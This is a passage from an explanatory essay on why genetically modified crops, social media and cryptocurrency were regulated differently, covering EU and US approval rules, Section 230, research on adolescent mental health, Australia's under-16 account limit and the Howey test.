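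European governments adopted similar laboratory rules, so the transatlantic split began only after Asilomar, when developers wanted to take modified organisms outdoors. In 1984 a federal judge stopped a planned trial of bacteria meant to protect potatoes from frost, because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic then had to decide how the law should classify modified organisms.

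### Existing laws in America, a new law in Europe

The Reagan administration's Coordinated Framework of 1986 regulated genetically modified organisms under existing statutes instead of creating a new one. The type of product determined which agencies and rules applied. Maize that makes its own insecticide, for example, is regulated by the Agriculture Department as a possible plant pest, by the EPA as a pesticide and by the FDA as a food. The guiding idea was that regulation should depend on a plant's traits rather than how it was bred. In 1992 the FDA therefore decided to treat most modified foods like any others, which is why consulting the agency about them is voluntary.

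In practice, the method of modification still mattered. The Agriculture Department had authority over plant pests, and most early modified crops fell under that authority only because developers had used DNA from a bacterium or virus that infects plants. In 2016 the department decided that it had no authority over a mushroom edited to resist browning, because the mushroom contained no such DNA.

In 1990 the EU passed a directive on the deliberate release of organisms whose genes had been altered in a way that does not happen through natural mating or recombination. It required approval for a tomato with one inserted gene, but not for a tomato bred by irradiating seeds to cause random mutations. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, and the European Commission wanted common rules so that products could cross borders.

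Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, describes the European and American approaches as distinct paradigms. Vogel observes that Europe's 1990 standards did not at first differ substantially from American ones, and that European policy changed only after opposition surfaced in 1996. If so, judging the process instead of the product did not by itself make Europe strict. The directive mattered more because it gave modified crops their own procedure, in which every national government had a vote. American state governors had no comparable vote.

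### How a member state could block a crop

Under the 1990 directive, an application to sell a modified crop went through up to five steps.

1. The company applied to one member state, whose authority assessed the risks to health and the environment.
2. If satisfied, that authority forwarded the application, and the other governments had 60 days to object.
3. If any of them objected, a committee of national officials voted on a draft decision from the Commission.
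4. If the committee did not approve the draft, it went to national ministers in the Council.
5. If the ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission adopted the draft itself.

Approval at the third and fourth steps required a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes. From 1995 the 15 member states had a total of 87 votes and a proposal needed 62, so any group with 26 could block it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing crops through the food chain.

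Formally, this was only a power to delay, because the Commission made the final decision. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize that most governments had declined to support. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks, under a clause that let a state provisionally restrict an approved crop if it had grounds to suspect a risk. In March 1999 all the Commission's members resigned over mismanagement, which left it in a weak position, and it stopped forcing approvals through.

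The EU replaced much of this procedure in 2003 and gave the scientific assessment to a new European Food Safety Authority. Governments still seldom produce a qualified majority either way, so the Commission usually decides alone. A 2015 law gave states a simpler way to ban the growing of a crop. A government could ask for its territory to be left out of the approval, and if the company did not object, the Commission made the change. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used this or a related option. An Italian farmer who had planted MON 810 despite the ban challenged the procedure, but the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld it in *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms* (2026).

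### What changed between 1996 and 1999

After years of insisting that British beef was safe, the British government announced on 20 March 1996 that ten people had a new and fatal brain disease, probably caught from cattle with mad cow disease. According to Vogel, the European Commission had accepted Britain's assurances on the advice of a veterinary committee that had a British chairman and mostly reflected the thinking of Britain's agriculture ministry. About 100 Europeans had died of the disease by 2003, far fewer than feared, but the affair badly damaged trust in the officials and scientists who vouched for food safety.

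Two weeks after the announcement, the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive the company's weedkiller. The first large shipments arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soybeans and unlabelled. A large share of processed foods contained soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Vogel quotes a Monsanto official on the "low burn level of anxiety about food safety" that existed when the company introduced its product. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to modified food rose from 29 to 40 per cent.

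The soybeans and the beef crisis arrived together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. Sales of a tomato purée suggest that the way the soybeans arrived made the reaction worse. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold purée from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper per gram than ordinary purée. It sold well for more than two years after the beef announcement, until the wider controversy over modified food affected it too.

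Shops acted before most governments did. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the big supermarkets followed in 1999. Customers could not see or taste any improvement in modified soya, so a retailer gained nothing by stocking it and could lose customers to a rival that advertised its absence. In 1999 another scandal, over Belgian food contaminated with the toxic chemical dioxin, brought down the Belgian government.

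Tiberghien and Papic attribute the EU's turn against genetically modified crops between 1997 and 1999 to campaigning groups, public concern and political uncertainty. The Commission's research and enterprise departments had favoured biotechnology since the early 1980s, but they lost the initiative. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a leading Green, stated the new position: "Europeans do not want genetically modified food—period." According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, which quotes him, he thought research findings would make no difference.

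The United States had its own scare in 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled nearly 300 products. Government scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the maize had caused them. In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling modified foods, but it never finished the rule. Congress required labels in a 2016 law that became binding in 2022. A similar scare might have transformed policy in Europe, but this one had little effect in the United States, where most people still trusted the FDA and had been eating modified food for four years.

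### The freeze and the trade ruling

The EU approved no new modified crops from October 1998 until May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and its panel ruled in their favour in 2006. The panel found that the EU had operated a general freeze on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, which unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications in dispute. It also found that nine national bans lacked a proper risk assessment.

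The panel objected to the EU's failure to reach decisions on applications. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. By then the EU had resumed approvals under the stricter rules of 2003, so the ruling mainly confirmed that a government may run a demanding approval system as long as it eventually answers applicants, and it did little to increase the planting of modified crops in Europe.

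### Who gained and who paid

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict such conflicts in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether a policy's benefits and costs are each concentrated on a small group or spread thinly over a large one. A small group with a lot at stake is much more likely to organise than millions of people who each have a little at stake.

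| Wilson's pattern | Who gains from the rule | Who pays for it | Usual politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Almost everyone, a little | Almost everyone, a little | Depends on general opinion | Early antitrust law |
| Interest-group | A small group, a lot | Another small group, a lot | Organised rivals bargain | Railway freight rates |
| Client | A small group, a lot | Almost everyone, a little | The small group quietly gets its way | Licences that limit entry to a trade |
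| Entrepreneurial | Almost everyone, a little | A small group, a lot | Fails unless a skilled advocate rouses the public | The 1962 drug amendments |

Strict approval of modified crops is a case of entrepreneurial politics, because it gives shoppers some protection but burdens seed companies and the farmers who want their seed. Campaigners therefore needed to rouse the public on both continents. The cooperative American arrangement looks more like client politics, since Vogel describes officials working closely with industry to bring a new technology to market, with little public participation.

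The first genetically modified crops were unusually easy to oppose because they offered shoppers little. Most of them tolerated a herbicide or produced an insecticide, which saved farmers money and earned seed companies a premium, but the food looked, tasted and cost about the same as before. Patients might protest if a regulator delayed a drug, as AIDS patients did in 1988, but shoppers had no similar reason to demand herbicide-tolerant soya.

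Producers in Europe also had less at stake. Just Food reports figures from Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel's comparison of the two systems. In 1996–97 the EU had 485 biotechnology companies with revenue of $3.1 billion, while the United States had about 1,300 with revenue of $18.6 billion. These figures cover the whole industry, including medicines, so they are only a rough guide to the lobby for modified seed. The freeze hurt some European firms, including seed developers in Germany, Belgium and Britain. But many European chemical companies earned more from pesticides than from modified seed, and insect-resistant crops threatened some of their pesticide sales.

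Wilson's scheme can't explain the different outcomes by itself, since strict rules would have put concentrated costs on seed companies in both places. But it helps explain why the same campaign met stronger resistance in America.

### Trade protection or distrust

American officials often said that the EU was protecting its farmers. Brookings' *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute* says the refusal to approve modified crops topped a long list of complaints about European farm trade. The suspicion had a precedent in the ban on hormone-treated beef, which the EU kept after losing at the WTO. The United States retaliated in 1999 with tariffs on $116 million of European exports. European farming also produced costly surpluses in the 1990s, so a seed that raised yields was less attractive there than in an exporting country.

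Trade only partly fits the protectionist explanation. The freeze cut American maize sales to Europe, which grows a lot of maize. But Europe kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. Protection may never have been the aim, or Europe may have allowed these imports because it grew little soya to protect and its livestock farmers wanted cheap feed. The order of events is better evidence. Public opposition rose first, then supermarkets acted, and most governments followed. Supermarkets had no reason to defend maize growers. Protection probably explains why few European farmers fought the freeze, but not why it began.

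Distrust explains the timing much better, though public opposition did not depend on mad cow disease everywhere. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against gene technology in food and farming, but Austria did not find its first case of the disease until 2001. Spain had the disease and still became Europe's main grower of modified maize.

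A general European dislike of tampering with nature is a less convincing explanation. McManigal (2013) compares British and American policy on modified crops and embryonic stem cells, and puts more weight on institutions than earlier work did. Britain was stricter than the United States on crops, but it licensed stem cell research on human embryos in 2001, the same year President Bush restricted federal funding for it. If Britons had simply been more anxious about interfering with life, it is hard to see why they would have accepted the embryo research.

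### Why Europeans accepted gene-made insulin

Since 1982 people with diabetes in Europe and America have injected human insulin made by modified bacteria, and European patients accepted it with little protest. European surveys have repeatedly found more support for medical uses of gene technology than for modified food. Both use the same basic technique, so the contrast suggests that people tolerate the technology when they can see how it benefits them.

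Suppose the possible damage *H* in the earlier threshold for blocking a product, *B*/(*B* + *H*), is 99. A shopper whose benefit *B* from modified soya is only 1 should refuse it if the chance of harm is above 1 per cent, while a patient who gains 99 from a medicine should accept it up to a 50 per cent chance. Distrust raises the chance of harm that people assume, so very little distrust is enough to make a shopper with almost nothing to gain refuse.

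Insulin also differs from soya in that the bacteria stay inside steel tanks, a doctor prescribes the product, and drug regulators had long required proof of safety. Production still met local opposition. Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt, and protests and a court ruling helped delay production until 1998, although German patients were already using imported insulin made the same way. The cheap tomato purée is a better test of whether visible benefits reduce opposition because it was an ordinary food, but its label let shoppers choose, and that choice may have mattered as much as the price. Visible benefits seem to reduce opposition considerably but not eliminate it.

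### Crop safety and the cost of delay

The evidence on eating these crops is reassuring. The US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods. A 2010 European Commission review of more than 130 research projects concluded that gene technology was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding.

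The environmental record is more mixed. Weeds resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate have become a serious problem in America, where many farmers relied on it year after year. British trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of modified beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because the weedkiller worked so well. Fields of modified maize had more of both than conventional ones. These effects came from how farmers used weedkiller, not from the inserted gene, which supports the American view that regulators should look at traits. The British results also support the European practice of large trials before approval, since nobody would otherwise have measured the effect on weeds and insects.

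Delaying modified crops also meant losing some of their benefits. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that the crops had on average raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, while cutting pesticide use by 37 per cent. Gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less. The German company BASF first applied to grow a potato with altered starch in 1996 and received permission in 2010. Two years later it gave up on selling modified crops in Europe. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that if the EU grew modified crops as widely as America does, emissions would fall by the equivalent of 7.5 per cent of those from EU farming. Most of that reduction depends on assumptions about how much land farmers elsewhere would no longer need to clear, so the estimate is much less certain than the field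 results.

Defenders of the EU rules argue that people are entitled to know how their food was made and to refuse it for their own reasons, whether or not anyone has proved the crops poisonous. Pollen and seed can also spread into neighbouring fields, where an organic farmer may lose the right to sell a crop as organic. And the good safety record covers only crops that developers chose to sell and regulators mostly examined first, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened without examination. These are reasonable arguments for labels, separation distances and some form of review, but they are weaker grounds for leaving a single application undecided for more than a decade.

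### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, made the process-based definition harder to apply. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with newer mutation techniques fell under the existing rules on modified organisms. A Commission study concluded in 2021 that those rules no longer suited such plants. One reason was that no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from one with the same DNA that could arise naturally, so border inspectors cannot reliably enforce the rules.

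The European Commission proposed a new law in 2023. The Council of the European Union (2026) adopted its position in April 2026. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Parliament approved the law on 17 June. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose own DNA a developer has edited, or which carry genes from plants that breeders could cross with them. It divides them into two categories. A category 1 plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one if it stays within these limits:

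- Each edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number of them.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such edits.
- Longer sequences may come only from the breeders' gene pool, and may not break up an existing gene unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
- The plant may have at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, or 40 in a plant with two sets and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

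Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide can't qualify for the EU's relaxed rules, however small the change. Those were the two main traits of the first genetically modified American crops, so the relaxed rules mostly cover plants unlike the ones that started the dispute.

A developer must still get a decision before growing a category 1 plant outdoors, which is formally step 4 on the precaution scale. The check itself is lighter, because the authority verifies the edits and does not assess safety. A national authority has 30 working days to report on a request for a field trial, other governments and the Commission have 20 days to object, and the decision follows within 10 working days. An uncontested request should therefore take about eleven weeks. Objections must concern whether the plant meets the criteria, which leaves much less room for the kind of blocking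 that caused the freeze. Offspring from ordinary crossing need no new check.

Food from category 1 plants will carry no special label, but seed bags will, and a public database will list the plants. Organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 includes all other plants the law covers. These still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states may still ban their cultivation. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules, as do edited animals and microorganisms. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) regret that the EU still has no separate pathway for edited animals and microorganisms.

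The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the change as regulating edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how developers made them. That is broadly right for category 1, though the seed labels and the organic ban still depend on the method. The politics had also changed. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, welcomed the law as a "landmark decision". European farmers had seen little to gain from modified seed in 1999, but by 2026 their main organisations wanted crops that could cope with drought and disease.

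GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the Council, and that a German organic breeding association has brought a separate case. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, said no evidence supported the law's assurance of safety, according to TASR's *PM Fico*. But Slovakia's Academy of Science supports the law. The consumer group SAFE (2026) backs the suit, arguing that the 2018 judgment classified all such plants as genetically modified organisms and that exempting some is therefore unlawful. This argument looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive, which the legislature can change. Slovakia will probably have to show that the law breaches the EU treaties, for instance their commitment to precaution.

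The Commission still has to write detailed rules on what data developers must submit, and it plans to finish them by July 2028. Until then, a gene-edited tomato needs the same authorisation as one carrying a fish gene.

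## Why social media reached mass use before regulation

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and had a billion monthly users by October 2012. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who used social networking sites rose from 7 per cent in 2005 to 65 per cent in 2015. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 95 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 use at least one platform, and that more than a third say they use social media "almost constantly". Until 2022, the EU did not require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the US Congress has never passed a general law of that kind.

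### No control point before launch

A regulator can stop a drug at the factory or a reactor at its site. But Facebook started on a rented server in 2004, when no agency had the job of examining new websites before users signed up. Few people at the time would have thought a student directory needed examining.

Requiring approval before launch might not have helped much. Facebook had no feed when it launched in 2004. The company introduced one overnight in September 2006 and kept it even though hundreds of thousands of users joined groups to protest. A regulator who had approved the original site would also have needed to review every major change.

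Governments could have created ways to restrict access to social media. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and from 2008 Apple and Google ran app stores that could have refused apps on a government's orders. Democracies mostly used neither option. A 1998 American law did require websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking new users for their date of birth. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, questioned eight services about the first half of 2024 and found that many still relied on the age a child typed in.

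### Section 230 and free speech

In most industries, a company that doesn't need approval before releasing a product still risks being sued over it. American social media platforms largely avoided that risk because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, before social media existed.

In 1991 a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York court ruled that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating. Congress removed this incentive in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its main clause forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. Another clause protects services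 that remove objectionable material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied the main clause even though the victim of false posts had told the service about them.

The same act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down that part for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but it left Section 230 in place, so platforms kept their immunity without the child-protection rules Congress had passed with it.

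Social networks had protection from lawsuits and needed no licence to operate. Nuclear companies also had protection from lawsuits, under the Price-Anderson Act, but they needed a licence to run a reactor. Because lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, the networks' immunity probably delayed knowledge of harm as well as compensation for it.

Both American parties want to change Section 230, but in opposite directions. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material, while Republicans think platforms already remove too much. Any new duty must also comply with the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. In 2024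 the court indicated that a platform's choice of which posts to show is protected expression.

But American law can't be the whole explanation. European law protected platforms only until they knew about illegal content, and Britain and Australia have no First Amendment. Governments in all these places still let social media grow for more than a decade with few specific rules.

### Growth ahead of the evidence

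The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised governments to favour technologies that they could alter later.

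One of the best studies of Facebook's effect on mental health was possible only because the site had already spread. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and published their results in 2022.

The American lawyer Peter Huber noticed a related bias in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983). Regulators screen new products strictly, often making the developer prove safety, but leave established products alone unless the government can prove harm. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, made companies notify the EPA about new chemicals but let about 60,000 existing ones stay on sale. Huber's political explanation was that banning an established product takes something away from people who will complain, whereas people who would have benefited from a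 blocked product may never hear of it. He thought strict screening could make the public less safe, because it may block a new product that would have replaced a more dangerous old one.

Social media fits only half of Huber's pattern. It never faced strict screening when it was new, but within about ten years it had the political protection of an established product. Regulators probably treat new products more strictly only when an agency already exists to screen them.

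### Users as allies of the platforms

Shoppers had little to gain from modified soya, so European politicians could restrict it without annoying many voters. Social media users would have noticed a restriction the same day. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) argue that people's daily reliance on the convenience of the largest platforms gives those companies a distinctive influence, which they call platform power. Politicians avoid rules that might take that convenience away. The company may not need to lobby, because politicians already expect users to be angry.

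Companies have often threatened to move jobs or investment elsewhere if a government regulates them. Culpepper and Thelen point out that this threat matters less for Google and Facebook, which employ relatively few people. Customers of older monopolies, such as electricity companies, depend on them but want the state to keep prices down. Platform users who pay nothing don't have that reason to want regulation. In 2015, according to CSIS, 74 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country.

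Some companies have openly organised their users against regulation. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app showing the long waits it said customers would face, and the city dropped the plan. This doesn't always work. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions that Google used its services to campaign against a proposed Australian law that would make it pay for news. Australia passed the law anyway in 2021.

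Politicians may also have overestimated how attached users were. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if everyone else stayed on it. But students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave the app. Many students seemed to use it mainly because their friends did. If so, heavy use is poor evidence that people would oppose a rule covering everyone.

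Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between users and platform companies to weaken when their interests visibly diverge, or when people start thinking as citizens instead of consumers, for instance about elections or privacy. Concern about children's mental health could separate parents from the platforms, even parents who liked using them.

### The evidence on harm to adolescents

In 2011, 36 per cent of American high-school girls reported in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. By 2021 the figure was 57 per cent. Smartphones and social media spread over the same period, but so did other possible causes, and the pandemic affected the 2021 survey. Researchers have so far tried to separate out the effect of social media by measuring it more directly.

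In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known argument that digital technology has only a small effect on adolescents' well-being. They used three surveys covering 355,358 American and British adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in many defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis and examined the full range of results. Use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06, which was similar to the association between well-being and regularly eating potatoes.

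Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022, objecting that the earlier analysis had combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. For social media use among girls alone, the typical association with poor mental health was between 0.11 and 0.24, depending on the survey. That is several times larger than in the earlier analysis, and larger than the association with binge drinking or hard drug use in the same data. It would still account for no more than about 6 per cent of the variation in girls' mental health.

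Neither analysis shows what causes what, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Braghieri and colleagues came closer by studying Facebook's arrival at colleges, although their subjects were slightly older. They found that access worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments, many of which asked people to use social media less. The average benefit was 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed very short experiments, in which people might suffer withdrawal, with longer ones that showed more benefit.

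The two estimates are almost identical, yet one side cites the first as evidence of harm and the other cites the second as evidence against it. Part of the disagreement is about whether such a small effect matters. Suppose 10 per cent of teenagers have symptoms severe enough to need treatment, and social media worsens everyone's mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If the symptoms follow a normal distribution, the share needing treatment rises to about 11.6 per cent. In a country with 20 million teenagers, that is more than 300,000 extra patients, although hardly any individual would notice the change in their own mental health. The effect on adolescents may differ from the effect on college students, and it probably varies a lot from one adolescent to another.

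Age may matter as well. Orben and colleagues found in 2022 that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, but not at most other ages. This gives some support for delaying use, though not for any exact age limit.

### How the dispute delayed rules

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. That December a committee of the US National Academies found that research did not show social media changed adolescents' health across the population. These conclusions can both be true. Because the government had to prove harm, the National Academies' conclusion favoured leaving platforms unregulated, whereas the Surgeon General's would have kept them from signing up children if they had to prove safety, as drug makers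 do.

American courts increased the burden of proving harm, because the Supreme Court's 2011 video game ruling had shown that correlations might not be enough to justify restricting speech. Judges blocked laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parents' consent for minors' accounts, though appeals courts later let similar laws in Mississippi and Florida take effect. Regulation also faced obstacles beyond the scientific dispute. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House, whose leaders worried mainly about censorship, never voted on it in that Congress.

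### Why the rules came when they did

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. The most damaging line came from a 2019 presentation about Instagram, which Facebook owned: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The evidence was weaker than that line suggests, because the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies and relied on their own opinion of the cause. Facebook replied that on the other 11 problems in the presentation, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

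The documents had a large political effect anyway, because they showed that Facebook had studied possible harms privately. Six months earlier its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that social apps could benefit mental health. Like the drug disasters, the leak seems to have helped proposals that already existed. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of its Online Safety Act in May 2021. Britain also had an identifiable victim in Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm. In 2022 a coroner found that such material had contributed to her death.

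| Measure | Step on the precaution scale | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | 2 | Makes platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess and reduce risks; fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | 2 | Makes services protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful content; fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue |
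| Australian minimum age law, 2024 | 5 for children's accounts; 2 for enforcement | Makes platforms take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts; fines of up to A$49.5 million |
| US jury verdicts, 2026 | 0 | Apply general liability law to harm that has already happened |

The EU law covers much more than children, including illegal goods and risks to elections, but newer rules elsewhere focus mainly on children. Parents could support an age limit without giving up their own accounts, and about two-thirds of parents in the Australian surveys supported one. Courts also accept restrictions on minors that they would reject for adults. In 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

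No single disaster preceded Australia's age limit for social media. Haidt argued in his bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that children should stay off social media until they are 16. The premier of South Australia has said he started work on a state ban after his wife read the book and told him to act. The national parliament passed a national version in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025.

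The limit is precautionary, since the science was still in dispute, but it is less strict than a ban on a drug. Children and parents face no penalty, and under-16s may still watch whatever platforms show without an account. To win a fine, the regulator must prove in court that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps", which involves examining what steps were available, how well they worked and what they cost (eSafety, 2026). Britain announced its own limit in June 2026. According to GMX, its technology minister wants to require "highly effective" age checks, which would make it harder for platforms to defend themselves by arguing that they had tried.

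### The American trials of 2026

Lawyers in the United States found a way around Section 230 by suing over the design of platforms instead of the posts on them. They argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay kept children using the apps compulsively. In 2023, a California judge allowed such claims to go ahead.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. The Los Angeles award was $6 million, tiny for companies of this size, but the trial was a test case for many similar suits. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)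 describes as resting on the services' addictive design. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The main legal objection is that design and content are hard to separate. An endless feed of dull posts would not keep anyone scrolling, so a suit over the feed may in effect be a suit over the posts, and Section 230 forbids such suits. If higher courts accept this objection, the verdicts will have little effect. Otherwise, platforms will face after-the-fact regulation in America on a scale they have avoided since 1996, and may redesign their products without any new statute.

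### First results from Australia

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). That nearly equals Australia's entire population under 16, including babies, so many of the accounts were probably duplicates or inactive. Surveys of children show a much smaller change.

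eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the limit and again about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

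The survey had no comparison group, so other events could have affected the answers. Barnes and colleagues tried to solve this by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, since the two groups should be alike except that the limit covers only the younger one. If the limit worked, use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. Among 408 adolescents, they found no clear jump in daily use or time spent. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

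This does not show that the limit had no effect. Barnes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so their study could easily miss a modest one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. Together, the two studies suggest a small reduction in use at most. They also provide almost no evidence on whether social media harms adolescents, because researchers can't learn much about the effects of using less from a limit that hardly changes use.

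The long-standing lack of a control point seems to explain much of the weak result. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Few had needed a workaround such as a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. More encouragingly for supporters of the limit, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. If children use these apps mainly because their friends do, this shift could eventually matter more than the number of accounts removed.

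In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and give eSafety more power to demand evidence, including from app stores, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Australia's highest court heard two challenges to the age limit in early November. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, reports that Reddit and a rights group both argue that the limit interferes with the freedom of political communication that Australian courts have found implied in the constitution.

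## How legal category and industry money shaped cryptocurrency rules

Facebook had no obvious regulator when it launched, but several American agencies could claim authority over cryptocurrency, and they disagreed about what it was.

Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, lets people send value to each other without a bank. A network of computers records every payment on a shared ledger called a blockchain. Thousands of other tokens followed. Some are used mainly for payments, some trade like gold, some resemble shares in a start-up, and some are more like concert tickets or trading cards.

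In the United States, each of these legal categories has a different regulator. Businesses that move money deal with the Treasury and state licensing offices. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, oversees commodities, but in ordinary cash trading it can pursue only fraud and manipulation. The SEC oversees securities and requires much more. A token outside all three categories is subject only to general consumer law.

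### The Howey test

Under American law, securities include shares, bonds and "investment contracts", a term that Congress left undefined. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey Company sold small strips of citrus grove in Florida, mostly to business and professional people from other states. Most buyers also signed a contract, usually for ten years, under which a sister company managed the trees, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the profits. The buyers legally owned land, but the court decided that they had bought a stake in a citrus business.

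Under the Howey test, a deal is a security if it meets all four of these conditions: someone invests money, the investment is in a common enterprise, the investor expects a profit, and that profit is expected to come from the efforts of others.

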